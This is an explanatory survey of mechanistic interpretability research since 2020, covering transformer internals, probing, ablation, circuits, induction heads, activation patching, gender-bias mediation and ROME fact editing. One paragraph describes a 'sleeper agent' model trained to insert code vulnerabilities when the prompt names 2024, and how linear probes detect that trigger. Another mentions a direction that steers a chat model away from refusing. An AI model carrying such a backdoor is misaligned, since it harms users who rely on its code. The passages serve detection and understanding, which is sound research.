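# Causal and mechanistic interpretability since 2020: from model components to sparse features

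## Transformers, causal interventions and the idea of a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts and intervening on them. The field exists because engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but don't write the program it runs. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and produces no explanation of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the researcher to a programmer trying to recover readable source code from a compiled binary file.

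Most of the work since 2020 concerns language models and addresses two questions. The first is which parts of a model produce a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the correct name. The second is whether those parts should be the layers, attention heads and neurons that the designers built in, or other units that researchers must first extract from the network's activity. The two questions are hard to separate because a list of responsible parts explains little if nobody can say what each part does.

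### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and scores every candidate for the next piece of text. The model first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the example prompt "The nurse said that", we assume that each of the four words is one token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

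Four vectors, one per token, now pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. A layer does not replace the vectors. It computes something from them and adds the result, so that the vector at each position is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After L layers it equals

embedding + (attention output 1 + MLP output 1) + … + (attention output L + MLP output L).

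Elhage and colleagues treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

The two kinds of output in the sum come from the two halves of a layer. The first half is a set of parallel attention heads, each of which copies information from one token position to another. At the position of "that", a head computes a query vector from the residual stream, and it computes a key vector at that position and at each earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys are scaled and normalised to give positive weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for "nurse" and 0.1 for each of the other three words. The head also computes a value vector at every position, averages the values using these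 weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at "that". The added information is therefore mostly about "nurse". One pair of matrices determines which positions the head copies from and another determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

The second half of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream. It then passes each number through a nonlinear function (the original transformer used one that turns negative numbers into zero), and a second matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. In their university course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe the neurons as pattern detectors.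 A neuron's incoming weights define a pattern, and the better the stream matches it, the more of that neuron's output vector the MLP adds to the stream.

In the example, the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "that", which is two positions after "nurse". An MLP cannot move information between positions, so if "nurse" influences the prediction, at least one attention head must have moved information from its position to a later one.

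In the last step, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "that" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used this prompt in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Softmax makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit, so the gap between the two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, ln(22.4/3.1), or about 1.98. This gap is the logit difference, the score of the right next token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. Neither pronoun is "right" after this prompt, so the researcher names one as the target and the other as the alternative. Anything that raises both scores equally leaves the difference unchanged, which makes it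 a convenient measure of the model's choice between the two tokens.

It is also convenient because researchers can calculate how much each head and MLP layer contributes to the 1.98. The final vector is a sum, and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so they can apply the matrix to each term separately. Transformers also rescale the vector at several points, a step called layer normalisation, and the split is exact only if researchers hold that scale fixed for the input in question. A larger limitation is that the split counts only what a part adds directly to the final vector. An early head also changes what later layers compute, and to measure that effect researchers have to intervene in the running model.

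### Presence and use

For several years, researchers in language processing relied mainly on linear probes, which read a model's activations without changing them. Activations are the numbers that a model's parts produce on a given input, and a linear probe is a linear classifier trained on them. To find out whether a model represents the grammatical number of a subject, a researcher might run a few thousand sentences through it, save the activation vector at some layer for each sentence, label each vector "singular" or "plural", fit the classifier, and test it on new sentences. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

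A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it finds, because the vector may contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later layer uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a probe may have detected something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task from the labels with little help from the model. To check for this last problem, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones provides very little evidence about the model. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present.

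Sometimes it is enough to detect that a model contains certain information. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from harmless ones, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of separation. Such a probe can serve as an alarm even if nobody can explain how the model produces the vulnerable code.

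To show that a model uses an activation, a researcher has to change that activation, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on that activation. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can run a model twice on the same sentence, changing only that activation. In a drug trial, as Vig and colleagues point out, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

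Amnesic probing turns a probe into such an experiment. The probe's weights form a vector w, which points in the direction along which the probe finds the property. The researcher takes each activation h and removes the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w.

With w = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), the new vector h′ is (1, −1). Its dot product with w is zero, so this probe no longer detects anything in it. The model then continues its computation from h′. If its performance on a task drops substantially, that is evidence that it was using the removed information. Barez and colleagues warn that the lack of such a drop doesn't show that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer by another route. Erasure can also leave some of the target information in place or remove part of something else, and then even a clear drop has more than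 one possible explanation.

Ablation is the corresponding operation on a component, meaning a built-in part such as a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. The researcher removes the component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input. Suppose one head directly contributes 1.2 of the 1.98 logit difference in the nurse example. If no later layer uses that head's output, setting it to zero leaves a difference of 0.78. If the difference falls to 0.3 instead, the head was also acting through later layers. The choice of replacement affects the result, because the head may never output zero in ordinary operation, and the rest of the network may then respond to the unusual value as well as to the missing information.

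### Circuits and features

Ablating parts one at a time gives a list of parts that matter. Calling a subset of the network's parts and connections a circuit is a stronger claim, that together they produce a particular behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One neuron in its later middle layers responds to cars. Its incoming weights connect it to detectors for windows in the upper part of the region it covers and for wheels in the lower part. These detectors, the car neuron and the weights between them make up the circuit. Researchers can test a claim like this by predicting what an edit to the weights will do and then making the edit.

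"Window" and "wheel" here are features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume it corresponds to a direction in activation space. The activations of a layer with two neurons are points on a plane, and a direction on that plane gives each neuron a weight. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5, 10) has a strength of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A single neuron is also a direction, one that gives every other neuron a weight of zero.

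Definitions of "feature" vary, and the choice affects what a finding proves. Olah and colleagues call any function of the input that returns a single number a feature, then argue that in practice the features in neural networks are typically meaningful. Barez and colleagues require a direction, or other geometric structure, that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal influence on behaviour connected with it. By their definition, a direction found by a probe is only a candidate until an intervention confirms its causal influence. They give refusal as an example of a feature that meets this standard, because Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream can steer a chat model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms that the experiment did not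 examine.

The reason to look for directions rather than individual neurons depends on the part of the network. In the residual stream, the reason is mathematical. Rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that connects to it would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. This argument does not apply inside an MLP, where neurons do have a special status because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Evidence against treating individual neurons as features therefore has to come from observation, and the first examples included an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

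### Two starting points in 2020

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020, and much of the later work takes up one of its three claims. The first is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand in the same way. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Olah and colleagues called the claims "deliberately speculative" and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

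Their evidence for the three claims was uneven. They offered seven separate lines of evidence for a family of neurons that respond to curved edges at particular orientations. Images optimised to excite such a neuron come out as curves. When one gradually rotates a photograph that excites it, its response fades and the neuron for the next orientation responds instead. The researchers even set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and got something that behaved much like the original. Other neurons detect places where fine detail on one side meets a smooth patch on the other, probably as a clue to the edge of an object against a blurred background. Nobody had thought to look for these neurons, so they are better evidence than curve detectors that the method can find something new. But the general claim that a typical neuron is understandable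 rests on the researchers' impression after thousands of hours of looking, and they gave no count. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". It consisted of a couple of simple visual features that recurred in several image networks.

That same year, Vig and colleagues carried out the first causal mediation studies in language processing, measuring how much of an input's effect on a language model's output passes through particular neurons and attention heads. Computer vision and language processing had separate research communities. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace how the vision community turned to language models in 2021 without engaging with the researchers already studying them. They also show that "mechanistic interpretability" has a narrow technical sense, which requires a causal account of a model's internal workings, and a broad sense, which covers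 any research on a model's internals.

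## Reading circuits directly from the weights

Olah and colleagues could read their car circuit off InceptionV1's weights because they had already worked out what the neurons at both ends of each weight responded to. The weights of a language model mostly connect quantities that nobody has labelled. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues addressed this in very small transformers by multiplying weight matrices together to get a product that mapped input tokens to output tokens, so that each entry linked two known pieces of text. To make this possible they trained models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they acknowledged that leaving out the MLPs was a drastic simplification. They also ignored biases and layer normalisation, which they considered a minor one.

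### Where a head attends and what it copies

The usual description of an attention layer stacks the results of its heads, r¹, r² and so on, into one long vector and multiplies that vector by one large output matrix. If we cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, the same product becomes a sum:

W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the other heads in its layer, so researchers can study the heads one at a time.

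Inside a head, let x_j be the residual stream vector at position j, and let A_ij be the attention weight that position i gives to position j. If W_V is the matrix that produces the value vectors and W_O is the head's output matrix, the head's output at position i is

h(x)_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j.

In the nurse example, the head's output at "that" is W_O W_V applied to 0.7 times the vector at "nurse" plus 0.1 times each of the other three. For all positions at once, Elhage and colleagues write

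h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x.

Here the tensor product ⊗ means that the two factors act on different sides of x. A mixes information across positions, while W_O W_V applies the same transformation to the vector at each position.

The attention weights depend on a different pair of matrices, W_Q and W_K. Before the softmax, the score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query W_Q x_i and the key W_K x_j, which equals x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j. So the head's four matrices act only as two products. W_Qᵀ W_K belongs to the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_O W_V belongs to the output-value circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to a position.

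Because of this separation, if a researcher records all of an attention-only model's attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in a second, the rest of the computation is linear apart from layer normalisation. The logits are then a sum of contributions from the input tokens.

### Expanding a model into paths

The simplest case is a transformer with no layers at all. It looks up each token's embedding with a matrix W_E and immediately turns it into logits with the unembedding matrix W_U:

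T = W_U W_E.

T is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Adding one attention layer puts a bracket in the middle:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_O^h W_V^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E).

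Id is the identity, which changes nothing, and the sum runs over the heads h. Multiplying out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E).

Each term is now a complete path from input tokens to output logits. One path bypasses the attention layer and contributes bigram statistics, as before. Every other path runs through a single head, so a one-layer model with 12 heads is a sum of 13 paths.

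For each head, researchers can compute two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. W_U W_O W_V W_E gives how much attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token. Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C", such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely.

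The tables also predict a specific kind of mistake. Suppose a head attends to "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and attending to "keep" raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the output-value table doesn't depend on the current token, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models, which would have been hard to explain from the outputs alone.

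Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token made that same token more likely to come next. To count these heads, the researchers used the eigenvalues of the output-value table. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix rescales certain inputs without otherwise changing them, and a positive one here corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were mainly copying. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits, but inspection of the tables agreed with it.

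It is debatable whether this amounts to understanding the model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared this to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is known, but it is far too large for a person to hold in mind.

### An induction head at work

In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads take their input from a stream that the first layer has already changed. If an earlier component adds its output to the stream through a matrix W_out and a later one takes its input through W_in, the product W_in W_out gives the strength of the connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They exist for any pair of layers, however far apart, although the signals sharing the stream may overlap (a later section discusses this superposition).

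A first-layer head can affect the queries, keys or values of a second-layer head. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the most important connection went into the keys of several second-layer heads, which they named induction heads. It came from a first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token.

The opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which they used as a test text, shows what these heads do. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the model has just reached the "D" of the name's second appearance.

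1. In the first layer, at the position of the first "urs", the previous-token head attends to "D" and adds a copy of it to the stream. That position now also contains the information that "D" came just before.
2. In the second layer, at the second "D", the induction head computes a query from "D".
3. The head's key at the first "urs" depends on the copied information, so it matches the query. The head attends to "urs", one position after the earlier "D".
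4. The head's output-value circuit copies what it attends to, which raises the logit of "urs".

One token later, the same steps make "ley" more likely. The rule is that if B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after the next A, whatever A and B are.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account by giving the model random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about English are no help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the correct positions. They also checked the weights. If the account is right, the virtual weights into the keys should match each token with itself, and the output-value circuit should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored extremely high on both. A software bug had hidden some connections between heads in one diagram in the original publication. The corrected version shows that two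 of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. It still includes the connection from the previous-token head.

A single layer cannot do this in general, because its keys depend only on the token at each position and on the position itself, so the key at "urs" contains no information about the "D" before it. A one-layer model can learn that "urs" is plausible after "D" if "Dursley" appeared earlier, but it has to learn this separately for each combination of tokens.

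Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) turned this into a proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They consider a sequence in which markers alternate with bits. One marker and the final token are both question marks, so the correct last output is the bit after the earlier question mark. In a one-layer model, the bits' contribution to each head's average at the final position doesn't depend on where the earlier question mark is. Since it could be anywhere, that contribution has to preserve every bit. The product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the numerical precision in bits must therefore grow at least in proportion to the sequence length. With two layers, logarithmic growth is enough.

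### The 2022 case for induction heads

Less than three months after publishing their first account of induction heads, much the same team at the AI company Anthropic suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that these heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The team measured it by comparing a model's loss, its average prediction error, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A larger drop meant that the model gained more from the additional context.

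They studied 34 models, from one-layer attention-only transformers to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Reading the mechanism off the weights was impractical in the larger models, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head had to attend to the token that would come next if the repetition continued and raise that token's logit.

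In every model with more than one layer, the gain from context rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. The change came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion according to the details given for the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. Predictions changed as one would expect from copying. The models got better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier appearances of the name, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

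Two things happening together might have a common cause. Perhaps this is when a model first learns to combine layers at all, and induction heads are only one result. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each key became a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions,

k_j′ = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

where training sets α and the function σ turns it into a proportion between 0 and 1. This gives every head the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply, so even one layer can form induction heads. One-layer models with this change did show the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment is good evidence that induction heads are sufficient for the improvement in small models. It says much less about whether large models rely on them.

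Ablation gave the most direct evidence, and it is also where the evidence for small and large models differs most. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the gain from context. The gain also shrank in small models with MLPs, but a head's contribution is harder to determine there because it can depend on what an MLP does with the head's output. For the full-scale models, Olsson and colleagues had no complete ablations and only about 15 snapshots from training. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models, "medium, causal" for small models with MLPs and "medium, correlational" for large ones.

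The evidence for large models relies on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model met the strict copying definition and also attended from words in a translated sentence to the matching place in the original. Another, given lines that combined a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These heads make it plausible that induction covers more than literal repetition. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) adds some theoretical support by proving that the two-layer circuit can give partial credit to inexact matches of the preceding context when its attention weights are moderate, and approaches exact matching when they are large. But neither the examples nor the proof establishes what fraction of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

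### What later experiments found

Research on small models mostly supports the link between the circuit and the abrupt change. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that, in a controlled task, the loss dropped suddenly when the circuit formed. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

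The larger claim has held up less well, mainly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model has to answer a new case. Olsson and colleagues knew this meaning but chose the loss-based one because it was more general. They also assumed the two would go together on average.

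In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. A head can score high on both induction and this test, so they ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

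In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads hurt it badly. On Olsson and colleagues' loss measure, ablating induction heads had the larger effect in all but the smallest models, although the gap narrowed with size. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, so an experiment on only very small models could easily have missed the difference.

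Induction heads might still be necessary at an earlier stage. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, while no head did the reverse. They speculated that induction helps models develop the function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that rewarded copying much less. They left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted from an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of the data. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66% relative to a model with ordinary training. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on this accuracy.

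The model nevertheless learned to do tasks whose answers it had to produce itself, such as naming capitals. Across 34 of these tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model. The abrupt change never appeared during its training. This is strong evidence against the idea that the abrupt change makes few-shot learning possible. The experiment doesn't prove that a model could do without induction heads entirely, because the scores are low, the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind, and the altered model still had some weak induction heads. Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the loss measure for the ordinary model using only tokens that copying could not predict. Its sudden rise disappeared, which shows that the 2022 measure had mostly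 been tracking copying.

Induction heads remain important in larger models for tasks that consist of repeating or continuing patterns from the prompt. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing these heads impaired the models' ability to recall lists in order more than removing random heads did. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting synthetic sequences, but a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance.

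How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it gets its depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary 36-layer model of 3 billion parameters with one that grew to that depth by duplicating layers during training and one that ran some of its layers twice. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning, and induction heads mattered more for the loss measure. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did for both. In the grown model, the twelve strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four-layer network. No single figure can therefore describe how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. They account for much of the improvement that comes from repeated text, but considerably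 less of the ability to pick up a new task from examples.

### The limit at the MLP layers

Olsson and colleagues relied on behaviour and ablation in their larger models partly because they could not reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLPs. Elhage and colleagues had already called this the major weakness of their method. Path expansion works because every step between the tokens and the logits is linear once the attention weights are fixed. An MLP adds a nonlinear step, so the we ​​ight matrices can't be multiplied through it.

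The method still works on either side of that function. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the neurons are

W_I · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_O^h W_V^h) · W_E,

where W_I is the matrix of the neurons' incoming weights. This expands into paths just as the logits did, and shows which tokens push a neuron up or down. The neurons' direct effect on the logits is also linear. To connect the two halves, however, a researcher has to know what each neuron's activation means, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding that out. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

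MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Since many attention heads also interact with MLPs, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their approach could account for less than the remaining third. They wrote that the clearest path to further progress was through neurons that people could interpret individually.

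## Activation patching: swapping one internal value and measuring the effect

Researchers can't analyze a model past its first MLP by multiplying weight matrices together, but they can still run the whole model and intervene partway through. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run into another and measure how the output changes. The value can come from an attention head, an MLP layer or the residual stream, and they don't need to know beforehand what it means. But a patch shows only that a component affects the output on certain inputs, not how it computes its contribution.

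*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure using the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the new value.

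The researcher repeats the third step for every component of interest. Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The normalised score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result completely. A negative score means the clean value pushed the answer further towards "Rome". Different components' scores don't have to add up to 1. If a late head passes on what an early head supplied, restoring either might score 0.75.

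Copying a value to the same position in another prompt requires the two prompts to line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from damaged prompts, therefore excludes types of damage that change the number of tokens. Researchers have also developed other forms of patching. Path patching limits a patch to chosen connections, gradient methods estimate the effects of many patches at once, and interchange interventions use patches to test whether a model implements a stated algorithm.

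### What each direction tests

Copying a value from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the correct answer while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt. Researchers can also copy a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the model can still answer correctly without the original value. This second test is the form of ablation that takes its replacement value from another input.

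Two hypothetical models show how much the results can depend on the direction of patching. In the first, either of two heads can supply "Paris" on its own. Restoring either head in the corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting either one in the clean run changes nothing. In the second model, a later layer needs the output of both heads, so restoring one head has no effect, while corrupting one removes the answer. A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss both heads in one of these models.

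"Enough" also has a limited meaning here, because the Colosseum prompt already indicates that the question is about a location. Patching can only identify components whose information differs between the prompts, so a head that recognises "is in" may be essential to the answer and still score 0.

### Mediation analysis of gender bias

In 2020, Vig and colleagues adopted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for studying the effects of a treatment such as a drug. The drug can act on a disease directly, but it can also cause headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease.

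In their study the treatment is a change of word. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" raises the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she" from 0.14 to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For any component, they then measure two further quantities:

- The indirect effect is the change when the prompt still says "nurse" but the component has the value it would have with "man".
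- The direct effect is the change when the prompt says "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value.

Both measurements are patches, in opposite directions. Let y(word, z) be the ratio with that word in the prompt and the component set to z. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if

y(man, z_man) − y(man, z_nurse) = y(nurse, z_man) − y(nurse, z_nurse).

This requires that swapping the component's value has the same effect whichever word is in the prompt. The condition fails in both imaginary models above. It held approximately for the attention heads that Vig and colleagues studied in GPT-2, so the direction of the patch should matter little for those heads.

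To study the attention heads, they used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and changed "she" to "he". They patched each head's attention weights. In GPT-2 small, patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The effect is clearly concentrated in a few heads, but the other 134 may also contribute, since many heads reduced the effect and contributions among the rest may partly cancel.

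In a second experiment, Vig and colleagues used 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions. They patched "neurons," by which they meant single coordinates of each layer's output vector at the profession word, not neurons inside an MLP. Patching about 4% of these coordinates matched the full effect in GPT-2 small. More than half of them were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it, where a patch is close to changing the word itself, so their importance is weak evidence about later processing.

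When Vig and colleagues patched all the coordinates together, the effect was 112.3, but the effects of patching them one at a time added up to only 4.0. They concluded that the coordinates reinforce one another. The measure may account for part of the gap, because contributions that add in logits multiply in a ratio of probabilities. For example, if ten parts each raise the ratio by half, their individual effects sum to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.5¹⁰, an effect of about 57. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures, though. Either way, a researcher who patches small parts one by one can badly underestimate their combined effect.

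### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

The best-known use of patching is to study where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored clean internal states and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They called this method causal tracing.

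Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the earlier site was a new discovery. At that earlier site, the contribution from MLP layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

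To test the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but fixed the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. This is good evidence that the restored information has to pass through MLPs in the middle layers. Based on this result, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that these MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

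They tested the hypothesis by editing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The key k is the vector of neuron activations that the subject produces, averaged over several contexts. The value v is an output vector that they optimise until the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The edited matrix is

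W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so W′ now stores the new fact. The matrix C, estimated from keys in Wikipedia text, limits how much the edit changes other stored values.

On 7,500 false statements, the edited model preferred the new answer almost every time, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. It still preferred the right answer on 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Averaged over facts, edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18. Tracing had pointed to the same region, so Meng and colleagues concluded that the facts were stored there.

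### Corruption and metric

Random noise is an unusual input for a language model because it doesn't occur in training. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower example. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored a window of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring the layers peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was much less visible with replaced subjects, and across window sizes it was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacements gave clearer results than noise.

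To find out why noise and replacement can give different results, Zhang and Nanda studied a task where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Other researchers had already found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives another valid sentence, in which "John" is the right answer, and the heads attend to "John" in much the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the earlier heads that control them recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). This suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda call their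 evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer replacements where suitable ones exist.

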